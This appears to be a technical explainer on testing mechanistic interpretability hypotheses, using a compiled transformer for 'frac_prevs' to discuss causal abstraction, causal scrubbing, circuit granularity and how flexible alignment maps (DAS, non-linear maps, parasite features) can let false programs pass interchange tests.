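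A failed test also doesn't prove that the program is the wrong description of the network. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss a causal structure that the network has. For example, the mistaken alignment of `is_x` with `tokens:x` fails on a network that runs exactly this program.

### Activations that belong to no variable

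The alignment for `frac_prevs` assigns only a small part of the network to program variables, but the strictest form of the definition also constrains the rest. An intervention that fixes only unassigned activations is compatible with every program state, so it corresponds to making no change to the program and must leave the program's variables unchanged. The compiled model does not meet this requirement because changing the output of MLP 2, which is not assigned to any variable, can change the final output.

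Beckers and Halpern give a physical example of the same difficulty. A detailed model contains an object's speed, height and mass, and a simpler one contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass does not rule out any combination of energies, because speed and height can still vary. It therefore corresponds to making no change in the simpler model, yet it changes both energies. Beckers and Halpern solve this by not allowing interventions on mass alone.

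Researchers do much the same when they test a network by intervening only on the input and on activations with an assigned variable. The unassigned activations still run, but the test no longer examines them. It therefore cannot show whether a correct explanation of `frac_prevs` should mention the two empty layers, and it can pass a program that omits a part the network needs.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Three neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁) and x₁ + x₂, and the output is half their sum. A program can leave out the third neuron and add x₁ and x₂ directly in the last step. This program agrees with the network on every swap of the first two neurons, although the network has no direct connection from the inputs to the output.

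Geiger and colleagues then merge the first two neurons into a single yes-or-no variable for whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The program returns x₁ if the variable is "yes" and x₂ if it is "no". They also call this program an abstraction of the network, but it fails the causal test if the test allows interventions on the new variable. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5, but a researcher sets the first two neurons to 7 and 0, their values when the inputs are 9 and 2. The network returns (7 + 0 + 8)/2 = 7.5, while the program returns 3 because the variable is now "yes".

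### Interventions limited to values from real inputs

Geiger and colleagues' alignment map for interchange interventions translates only activations that some input produces. Replacing a mark with its mean of 1/4 therefore has no counterpart in `frac_prevs`, and the test does not cover it. Beckers and colleagues justify such limits with the example of setting a room to 70°F. Someone who does this is not thinking of the case where one corner is superheated and the rest frozen so that the average is 70°F, and a description of the room's temperature can be useful even if it fails in that case.

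The test cannot check a variable that has the same value for every input. Suppose the program treats `prevs` as a variable, aligned with the attention pattern of Attn 2. Replacing `prevs` with a selector that picks all four letters gives 1/2 at every position, and the network returns the same output if a researcher forces Attn 2 to spread its attention evenly over the letters. But no interchange intervention can make this change, because every four-letter input produces the same attention pattern. A rival program could calculate `prevs`, leave it unused and average the marks up to each position by a fixed rule. It would pass every interchange intervention that the real program passes, and only the forced change of pattern would show that it does not describe the network.

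*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) makes the same point in general terms. Allowing fewer interventions weakens the connection between the two models. In one of its examples, a simplified model still counts as an exact transformation after losing one of its causal links. Beckers and Halpern give the extreme case, in which the input is fixed and the only intervention allowed is to do nothing. Two unrelated models then qualify as exact transformations of each other.

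### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It turns an explanation into a set of resamplings that, according to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, should preserve the network's behaviour. The procedure works backwards from the output:

1. If the explanation leaves out a connection, the researcher replaces what it carries with values from a random input.
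2. If the explanation includes the connection, the replacement comes from a random input on which the receiving part's program variable has the same value.
3. The researcher repeats this for the parts that feed into each connection until the procedure reaches the input.

For `bos, x, a, c, x`, the letter that MLP 1 reads at the first position can come from any input that starts with x, and the letter it reads at the second position can come from any input whose second letter is not x. All the marks and the output stay the same. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

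Causal scrubbing randomises whatever the explanation omits, unlike an interchange test that leaves unassigned activations unchanged. An explanation of `frac_prevs` that omitted the connection from MLP 1 to Attn 2 would therefore fail, but one that omitted the positions would pass, as it does in other tests that resample from inputs of the same length.

Causal scrubbing uses the program only to decide which inputs count as equivalent. Geiger and colleagues point out that it never intervenes on the program, so it doesn't show that interventions on the program match interventions on the network. In their framework, it tests only a model with three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether scrubbing is on.

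Rival explanations can therefore get the same score. `is_x` and `not_x` divide inputs into the same two groups, so scrubbing treats them identically, which is harmless. The false claim that the `is_x` dimension stores the exact letter also passes, because it only rules out some of the replacements that the true claim permits. An explanation that includes every connection and gives every variable a different value for each input passes on any network, because the only replacement it permits is the original input.

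Scrubbing can also accept a backup that does not exist. Suppose someone claims that Attn 2 reads the letters as well as the marks, and counts an x if either of them shows one. Every replacement that scrubbing makes keeps the letters and the marks consistent with each other, so the output never changes and the claim passes. The hand check separates the two programs, because it changes the first mark and leaves the letter alone:

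| | Output with the first mark set to 0 |
|---|---|
| Network | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| Program with the supposed backup | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

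## The level of detail at which an explanation is correct

The source program for `frac_prevs` passes the causal test on its compiled model, and so does a shorter program that computes the fractions directly from the letters. The shorter program leaves out the marks, but nothing in it is false. Geiger and colleagues compare such pairs to two descriptions of a computer, one in terms of the bits the hardware changes and one in terms of the assembly code it runs. Both are exact, but the second is less detailed. A test with a single reference answer fixes a level of detail, so a method can lose points for a true description at another level.

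### Three ways to make a causal model coarser

Geiger and colleagues define three operations:

- Dropping variables, which they call marginalisation. Whatever depended on a dropped variable now depends directly on that variable's causes.
- Merging variables. Several variables become one, whose value is the list of all their values.
- Merging values. Several values of one variable count as the same value.

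They show that these operations, in this order, can reproduce any alignment map that gives each program variable its own group of activations. For example, the compiler's map for `frac_prevs` starts with the 350 variables of the residual stream and drops all but 32, which are the four marks, the four outputs, and six token dimensions at each of the four letters. It then merges each set of six token dimensions into one letter variable, which leaves the program's twelve variables. Finally, it merges output values that differ only by a rounding error. The source program is therefore already a coarse description of the network.

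A researcher can apply the same operations to the program itself, with its letters T_i, marks X_i and outputs F_i.

If the researcher drops the marks, F_i becomes the share of the letters up to position i that are x. The researcher can then no longer ask what happens if the first mark changes to 0 while the first letter stays x. The program still agrees with the network on every intervention that does not change the dropped marks.

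Merging the four marks gives one variable with 16 values. Setting it to 0, 0, 0, 1 still produces the outputs 0, 0, 0, 1/4. But the researcher can no longer fix one mark and let the other three respond to their letters.

The letters a, b and c can be merged into a single value, "other", because they have the same effect on the marks. Geiger and colleagues relate this merging to an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, "the output fell because the first letter became an a" is too specific, since b or c would have had the same effect.

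Some merges go wrong. Suppose the researcher merges the 16 combinations of marks according to how many 1s they contain:

| Marks | Total | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 |

The total determines the last output but not the first or the third, so the merge is invalid if the program includes all four outputs and valid if the researcher first drops all but the last. Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example of the same failure, in which X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. Merging the two values of X leaves Y undetermined, so the coarser model allows both 2 and 3 even where the detailed model gives only 2.

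In the least detailed explanation, the researcher drops the marks, merges the letters into one input with 256 possible values, and merges the fractions into one output with 16 possible values.

| Description of `frac_prevs` | Variables | What a researcher can set, apart from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 350 | Any activation |
| Source program | 12 | Each letter and each mark |
| Marks merged | 9 | Each letter, or all the marks together |
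| Marks dropped | 8 | Each letter |
| Input and output | 2 | The whole input |

Geiger and colleagues treat methods that examine only a model's behaviour as tests of such a two-variable chain. Any network that returns the right fractions passes, including one that looks up each of the 256 inputs in a table. The two-variable description is true of the compiled model but does not explain how the model gets its answer.

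### Telling a coarser account from a conflicting one

Geiger and colleagues note that applying two exact transformations in a row gives another exact transformation. So if a detailed program describes a network, every program correctly derived from it by dropping and merging its parts also describes the network.

A correct summary can become false when details are added, so a researcher who has confirmed the summary still has to test those details. For example, the all-shares program calculates the share of every letter and then picks out the share of x. Without its marks and shares for a, b and c, it is `frac_prevs` with an extra copying step. But the full all-shares program does not correctly describe the compiled model, which does not keep the share of a.

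A scorer comparing two explanations of the same network can therefore first check whether dropping and merging turns one into the other, with the shared variables still assigned to the same activations. If so, one is a coarser version of the other and they are compatible. If not, the scorer looks for an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results. Such an intervention shows that they conflict, and running it on the network shows which of them is wrong, or that both are. If there is no such intervention, both may be true, as when one explains how the model makes the marks and the other explains how it averages them.

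"Attn 2 counts the x's so far" is a borderline case. The head actually writes fractions, but anyone who knows the position can convert them:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of Attn 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Number of letters so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Count of x's | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a program computes the count and then divides it by the number of letters. If the alignment map is allowed to use a different conversion between count and fraction at each position, this program agrees with the network whenever a researcher replaces a value with one from the same position in another input. By that test, the count is only a relabelling of the fraction, much as `not_x` is a relabelling of `is_x`.

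Suppose the researcher copies the head's output from the second letter to the last. Both values are 1/2, so the network's last output stays at 1/2. In the counting program, the same change moves a count of 1 to the last letter, and the output becomes 1/4. The two explanations conflict if the test treats the head's output as one quantity that has the same meaning at every position, but not if it gives each position a separate variable. The scorer has to choose one of these treatments before marking "counts" right or wrong. Under either one, MLP 2 is idle, so the division does not happen there.

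### Circuits with larger and smaller parts

The nodes of a circuit are merged variables too. In a graph of heads and MLP layers, the node for MLP 1 stands for everything the layer writes at every position.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability", which introduced ACDC, gives two graphs of `frac_prevs`. The reference graph has 10 edges between components. The other separates individual neurons and residual stream dimensions, and contains only what the calculation uses. In a graph of whole components, the edge from the embedding to MLP 1 covers all twelve dimensions that the embedding fills, so a reader cannot tell whether the layer uses the letter or its position. A graph of single dimensions shows that the letter is enough. Merging nodes turns the detailed graph into a coarser one, but splitting the nodes of a coarse graph takes new experiments.

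Splitting an attention head into query, key and value nodes also adds information. The query is what the selecting position contributes to the attention score, the key is what the position under consideration contributes, and the value is what the head copies. With Attn 2 as a single node, the embedding and MLP 1 both feed into it, as they also would if the marks affected the head's attention scores. With separate nodes, the embedding feeds the query and the key, and MLP 1 feeds the value, so the marks determine what the head copies but not which positions it attends to.

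A graph can also separate token positions. The connection from MLP 1 to Attn 2 covers 16 pairs of a mark and an output, but only the ten in which the mark does not come after the output matter. The line `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` imposes this restriction, so a circuit without positions cannot show that line, one of the program's three.

The same limitation affects trained models. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, one head does a different job at each of two token positions. ACDC's developers did not separate positions there because the long inputs would have made the search much slower, so the resulting circuit could not show the two jobs. Researchers did separate positions in a study of how GPT-2 chooses "he" or "she", and ACDC's graph showed that the eighth of the model's twelve MLP layers mattered particularly at the word "is".

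### Keeping components or keeping connections

Researchers can also test the same circuit in two ways. An edge-level test keeps the normal signal only on the connections in the circuit. A source-level test keeps it on every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on their 75 circuits for copying. They took the connections that ACDC had selected in every band of word frequency and in the mixed control. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was about 12% with these connections alone and about 97% with all the outgoing connections of the same components. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 percentage points.

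They interpret this as evidence that causal structure looks different at different scales. A simpler reading is that the source-level test runs a larger circuit than the one ACDC found. The components can be enough when they keep all their connections, even if the connections ACDC found are not enough on their own. It is therefore a mistake to report the higher score as the accuracy of the smaller circuit.

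The study's finding that different circuits can do the same work also rests on comparing their connections. Overlap is measured with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency band had an average overlap of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. In the smallest model, the figures were 0.795 and 0.763.

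The connections that ACDC selected for only one band gave 0% accuracy on their own, and at most 2% of them appeared in all three runs. When the researchers added them to the shared connections, the accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where ACDC had found them. This small difference disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead of resampled values.

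The swaps of internal activations between bands did not depend on the circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, nearly the same rate as for swaps within a band.

The results were similar for 75 more circuits for subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Connections from one band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much. Unlike in the copying task, however, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

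None of these circuits specifies token positions, because ACDC kept or deleted each connection at every position at once. Two bands could use the same connection at different positions, and the transfer tests would not show the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues found very small but statistically reliable differences between bands in how the importance of shared connections was spread over positions.

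### Turning a list of components into a list of connections

InterpBench, the collection of retrained models with known circuits, provides references that list connections, but its own evaluation program keeps whole nodes. Geng and colleagues wanted to use these references in tests that keep or remove individual connections. They point out that keeping only the listed connections can drop signals that the nodes send elsewhere, which InterpBench's evaluation preserves.

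They therefore kept every outgoing connection of every node in the reference, counting a head's query, key and value separately. The references grew considerably:

| InterpBench task | Listed connections | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 30 | 587 |
| 2 | 14 | 177 |
| 97 | 20 | 127 |
| 25 | 10 | 72 |

For the ten models the researchers used, the converted circuits gave the same answers as InterpBench's evaluation at every scored position, whether the replacements were resampled values, means or zeros. The researchers excluded one other task because they could not get its conversion to work.

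The converted circuit reproduces the node-based test, but it is a poor list of the connections that matter. For task 113, a method that returned exactly the 30 listed connections would find only 5% of the 587 in the converted circuit. If a method returned all 587, 95% of them would count as wrong against the original list.

Applying the same conversion to `frac_prevs` shows where the extra connections come from. With the head split into query, key and value, five connections are enough: the embedding to MLP 1, to the query and to the key, MLP 1 to the value, and Attn 2 to the output. Keeping every outgoing connection of the embedding, MLP 1 and Attn 2 gives 16. The other 11 make no difference, because Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions and the receiving components don't read the signals these connections carry. A retrained model isn't guaranteed to work this way, so some of its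 unlisted connections may matter.

Circuits that researchers found by hand in language models need a similar conversion. The published circuit for completing a sentence with the right name describes how groups of heads interact. ACDC's developers connected every head in one group to every head in the next and got 1,041 edges, while the version that Geng and colleagues used has 963. A method's score against either list therefore depends partly on the conversion.

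### Do two checkpoints share a circuit?

The unit of comparison matters even more when researchers compare different networks. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Four of the nine tasks need one proof rule, and the other five combine several. They trained both ordinary models and sparse ones, in which 25% to 90% of the weights had to be zero.

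They extracted three objects from a model:

- a compact circuit that preserves its predictions;
- a wider graph that also includes the parts that read from and write to the residual stream;
- a graph that they pruned to the smallest size they tested that stayed within a fixed limit on the prediction error.

The main comparison is between an ordinary checkpoint (a saved state of a model) and one with 75% of its weights at zero. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between their lists of the ten highest-scoring items, averaged over 16 combinations of task and extracted object. The first three rows of the table cover proofs that both models got right. The last two rows come from a separate analysis that scored individual weights.

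| Unit of comparison | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by head order | 0.666 | – |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | – |
| Groups of similar connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Attention heads, scored from their weights | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Individual weights | 0 | 0 |

Most of the contrast between heads and connections came from the rule for breaking ties, not from a real difference between the two levels. Many of the 1,024 heads had the same score, and choosing among them in a fixed order tends to put the same heads on both lists. The first row alone is therefore weak evidence that the checkpoints share most of their circuit.

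Two circuits can share a mechanism even when their overlap is low. The heads within a layer can be renumbered without changing what the network computes, so a comparison by head number can miss a shared mechanism. In one pair of circuits that Sheng and Fu traced, both checkpoints followed the same general path, though the individual components differed. A head selected information from the prompt and wrote it to the residual stream, and later MLP layers raised the score of the correct proof step. The two checkpoints share a mechanism at the level of that path, but we cannot tell from one example how often this happens.

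High overlap can be equally uninformative. When the researchers repeatedly extracted circuits from the same checkpoint, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but a random baseline of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model.

Other conclusions depended less on the level of detail. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing a model before reinforcement learning and ranked them by the share of nodes in the extracted graph. The ranking stayed the same whether they merged or split queries and keys, and the shares changed by at most 0.024. But graphs of the same size can contain different components, so a stable ranking by size does not show that the extracted circuit stayed the same.

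### Does the source program have a privileged level?

The best argument for treating the source program as the correct level of detail is that it was the transformer's design. The programmer chose its variables, and Tracr gave most of them their own dimensions, where a researcher can change them one at a time. The program also contains more information than any coarser version of it. And if a test is meant to show whether a method can recover the design, it can reasonably require the source program as the answer.

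The compiler changes the program's level of detail. When a programmer writes both `not_x` and `is_x`, the compiler merges them into one step, and it puts `prevs` and `frac_prevs` into one head. It splits the expression `selector_width(smaller)` between a head that produces 1/(1+w) and an MLP that converts this to a count. An explanation that follows the code line by line can therefore include a step that the model does not perform and omit one that it does.

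A compiled model has true descriptions that are more detailed than its source program. For example, the program does not include the score of the bos marker, so nobody could predict from the code that zeroing the position dimensions makes every output 0. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the physiologist Denis Noble, who argues from models of heart cells that complex systems have no privileged level of causation. This also seems right for a compiled model. The programmer's intentions explain why the weights have the values they do, but they do not make one exact description of those weights truer than another.

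If a benchmark needs a default level, the variables that the compiler gives their own dimensions are a better choice than the lines of code. These variables include 1/(1+w) but not `not_x`, and a researcher can check them against the weights without knowing what the programmer wrote. This choice still depends on how Tracr arranges the residual stream, because the variables no longer have their own dimensions after a rotation.

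## How a wrong program can pass the causal test

Tracr's labels show which dimension of a compiled model holds which variable. In a trained network, or in a compiled model with a rotated residual stream, researchers have to search for this alignment map between variables and activations. A common method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust the map so that the results of as many interchange interventions as possible match the program's. If the search has too much freedom, it can find a map that passes this test even for a program that the network does not run.

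### A false program for `frac_prevs`

Two dimensions are enough to show this. At each letter after MLP 1, let u be the dimension `tokens:a`, which is 1 if the letter is an a and 0 otherwise, and let s be `is_x`. Attn 2 averages s, and no later layer reads u. The false program is:

```
is_a = (tokens == "a")
rest = (tokens == "x") - (tokens == "a")
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_a + rest)
```

The variable `rest` is 1 for x, −1 for a and 0 for any other letter. Adding `is_a` to it gives 1 for x and 0 for every other letter, so the output is always correct. The program computes `rest` directly from the letter, so overwriting `is_a` does not change `rest`.

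The alignment map uses new coordinates for the two dimensions, u and s − u. This loses no information, because adding the two gives s. The map assigns `is_a` to u and `rest` to s − u.

Suppose the input is `bos, x, a, c, x`, and a researcher replaces `is_a` at the third letter with its value from `bos, x, a, a, x`, which is 1.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u before the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
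| u after the swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s − u, held fixed | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| s after the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Network's output | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| False program's output | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

Raising u by 1 while holding s − u fixed also raises s by 1. The intervention therefore writes an extra x into the dimension that Attn 2 reads, and the output changes as if the network were using u.

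The same happens with every other swap. If u and s are the values on the original input and u′ and s′ those on the other input, then:

- replacing `is_a` turns s into s + (u′ − u);
- replacing `rest` turns s into u + (s′ − u′);
- replacing both turns s into s′.

The sum `is_a + rest` changes in exactly the same way, so the false program has an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Some swaps produce marks of −1 or 2, which no real input produces, but the program and the network still agree, and they would agree even if a test inserted arbitrary numbers. Each coordinate also holds exactly the number that the program assigns to it, so the program does not fail for the reason that ruled out the claim that `is_x` stores the exact letter.

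### What narrower and wider maps allow

The false program fails under every neuron-aligned map, because such a map can only assign whole dimensions to variables. The two inputs in the example differ only in `tokens:a` and `tokens:c` at the third letter, and Attn 2 reads neither. Swapping any set of whole dimensions after MLP 1 therefore leaves the output at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, while the false program predicts a change.

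A rotation allows more. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives one that lies halfway between u and s. A swap along this axis turns s into

s + ½(u′ − u) + ½(s′ − s).

At the letter c, s rises from 0 to 1/2, so Attn 2 counts half an x. No other angle between u and s gives a larger rise, because at an angle θ the fraction of the difference in u that reaches s is sin θ cos θ, which is at most 1/2.

| Alignment map | s at the letter c | Output at the four letters |
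|---|---|---|
| Whole dimensions | 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2, 5/8 |
| u and s − u | 1 | 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 |

The difference comes from how the researcher measures and changes a variable under each map. In a rotation, the researcher does both along the same direction. With u and s − u, the researcher measures u but changes it by moving the activation along u and s together.

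The rotation fails here because `frac_prevs` returns exact fractions. If a network only had to output one of two words, half a shift might change its output. If the unread dimension held 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the same swap would add a whole x.

The case against the all-shares program, which needs the share of the letter a, also depends on limiting the map to one position at a time. After Attn 2, the letters are still in the token dimensions at their own positions. A linear map over all positions can therefore compute the share of a by averaging `tokens:a` up to each letter. Swapping that share changes only unread dimensions, so the transformer's output stays the same. The program discards the share, so it also predicts no change and passes the test with this map.

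### Maps without limits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations. Every algorithm then passes on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
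- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

The result covers interventions that take their values from real inputs. The proof relies on a layer's activations identifying the input, which lets the map give every new coordinate a number that encodes the layer's whole state. Swapping one coordinate usually creates a combination that no input produces. The map can translate that combination back into any unused set of activations, and is built to use one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map is a lookup table for those answers. An unused set is always available because there are only countably many combinations but uncountably many suitable sets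 of activations.

The researchers then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained a small three-layer network on the task for which Geiger and colleagues had built a network by hand, but used two pairs of vectors instead of shapes. One candidate program again checks each pair and then compares the two results. With rotations as maps, its accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer kept the two results apart there. With reversible neural networks as maps, its accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

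Another program, which first copies the first vector, stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were too small, because the vector seemed recoverable from the activations.

Another experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name. The program first determines the order in which the names appear and then chooses one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models do not meet the theorem's fifth condition, so the theorem does not cover these experiments.

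The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had almost perfect accuracy from the start. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only after training finished. That makes rotations look more informative, although the researchers say they cannot formally justify this intuition.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. When the researchers tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low.

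### Dormant pathways

Simple maps can also mislead, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, because changing it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The third passes x to the output.

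Suppose x is 1 and a researcher swaps in the value from a run where x is 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two hidden units. The hidden units change from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had swapped the third unit. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected unit and reaches the output through the dormant unit. As in the rotation of `frac_prevs`, only half the difference is transferred, but the weight of 2 doubles it.

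Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing the right name. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the MLP layer with index 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little. The layer's 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so it has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, where changes don't affect its output. For comparison, they also found a direction in the residual stream. They then removed each direction's null-space part and repeated the swap.

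| What the researchers swapped | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A value above 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one after the swap. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, while the residual stream direction keeps most of its effect. In the first row, swapping the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but swapping a single direction within that layer weakened it considerably.

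Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that using a null space need not be a fault, because real inputs make activations vary in many directions and there is no reason a genuine representation should exclude the directions that the next layer ignores.

They apply the null-space test to the third unit of the copying network, which both sides consider genuine. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap with the remainder alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8, while the full swap raises it to 5. The remainder produces only 20% of the full effect, so the direction fails the test.

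However, that figure depends on the vector's length. The swapping formula of Makelov and colleagues requires a vector of length 1, and stretching the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. But the illusory direction then passes too, because its remainder points the same way. The copying network's output responds to only one direction, so the test cannot distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one. In GPT-2's MLP layer, hundreds of directions affect the output, so there is more for the test to compare.

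Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. They interpret a change in 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, and report about 85% in their own work on another model. The other measure, the share of the preference removed, can look impressive even when the answer stays the same, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and about half the preference is gone. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

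A second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction fits a trivial program that always returns the answer from the other input. They want researchers to train on many examples and test on different ones.

Both sides accept that the copying network has no single correct set of axes. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the genuine one. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. The false program for `frac_prevs` has the same form, `is_a` + (`is_x` − `is_a`). It makes no wrong prediction about u and s. Someone could rebuild the model so that u and s − u are separate dimensions and Attn 2 reads both.

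The best reason to call the program false is that `rest` mixes the work of two components, since the embedding writes u and MLP 1 writes s. Makelov and colleagues say such mixing distinguishes their real examples from the copying network. Replacing the letters that the embedding sends directly to Attn 2 leaves the output unchanged, whichever coordinates the model uses. In the rebuilt model, an `a` adds 1 through one dimension and −1 through the other, so the contribution of `is_a` always cancels, even though the program includes it as a step towards the output.

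### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) extend the problem to directions that a network does use in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, and swapping the combined variable makes it look as if the model uses "is" after "man" and "are" after "woman".

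The definition of a parasite feature involves two directions:

- Along a **discriminative direction**, the activation is above some positive threshold for every input of one kind and below the negative of that threshold for every input of the other kind.
- Along a **steering direction**, an activation above a threshold always leads to one kind of output, and one below the negative of that threshold to the other.

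A map finds a parasite feature if it uses a difference along one direction to move the activation along another, although the network does not connect the two. In `frac_prevs`, the first direction is u, which separates the letter a from the other letters, and the second is s, which steers the output. The network normally uses s, unlike the dormant unit in the copying network.

Suppose the map moves the activation along the steering direction by λ times the difference along the discriminative one. Let d and t be the thresholds for discriminating and steering, and let m be the largest steering value, positive or negative, on any input. Inputs of different kinds are more than 2d apart, so the swap always changes the output if 2dλ is larger than m + t. Inputs of the same kind differ by at most r. If rλ is smaller than g, the smallest distance between any activation and a steering threshold, swaps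 between them leave the output alone. A suitable λ exists whenever

(m + t) / 2d < g / r.

The condition therefore favours inputs that form two tight, well-separated groups. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map then makes the false program pass. Rotations cannot amplify a difference, but they prove a similar result for them if d is larger than m + t and inputs of the same kind do not vary too much.

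The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, this was enough for the subject's gender to control whether the verb was singular or plural, even on sentence pairs held out from training. Rotations alone had some effect, but less consistently.

The second experiment concerned two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. The benchmark MIB had proposed a program with a variable for whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map found it.

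Carrying is a plausible step in addition, so this success could reflect a real variable. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt it:

- In the plane that the map found, one diagonal separated the inputs and the other, at right angles to it, controlled the output. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the two could line up.
- Removing the plane reduced the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.
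- The same kind of map could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, though a real carry changes it by 10.

The third result is the most persuasive. The method also found nine false variables, so its finding a tenth is weak evidence that the tenth is real. The removal test is less conclusive because removing the plane had slightly more effect than removing random ones, and later layers may have compensated for its loss. The model might also represent the carry in a non-linear way that this map did not find.

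### What would rule out a false program

The most direct remedy is to restrict the map. On a compiled model with its original axes, `frac_prevs` passes the causal test under whole-dimension maps and the false program fails. After a rotation of the residual stream, however, `frac_prevs` can fail too, and researchers have to allow rotations in the map for it to pass again.

The proof in *Parasite Features* shows that rotations are not a complete safeguard. In GPT-2 medium, rotations were about as good as the more flexible maps at making gender control the verb, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46. The researchers leave open whether those rotations found parasite features. For non-linear maps, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends weighing accuracy against complexity but offers no general rule for doing so. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes and did not settle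 it.

Testing on new inputs helps detect maps that memorise, like the one that failed on unfamiliar names, but not maps that rely on parasite features. In another experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a map made a language model's judgement of a sentence depend on whether its subject was food or entertainment, and the effect carried over to nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data. The false program for `frac_prevs` passes on every possible input.

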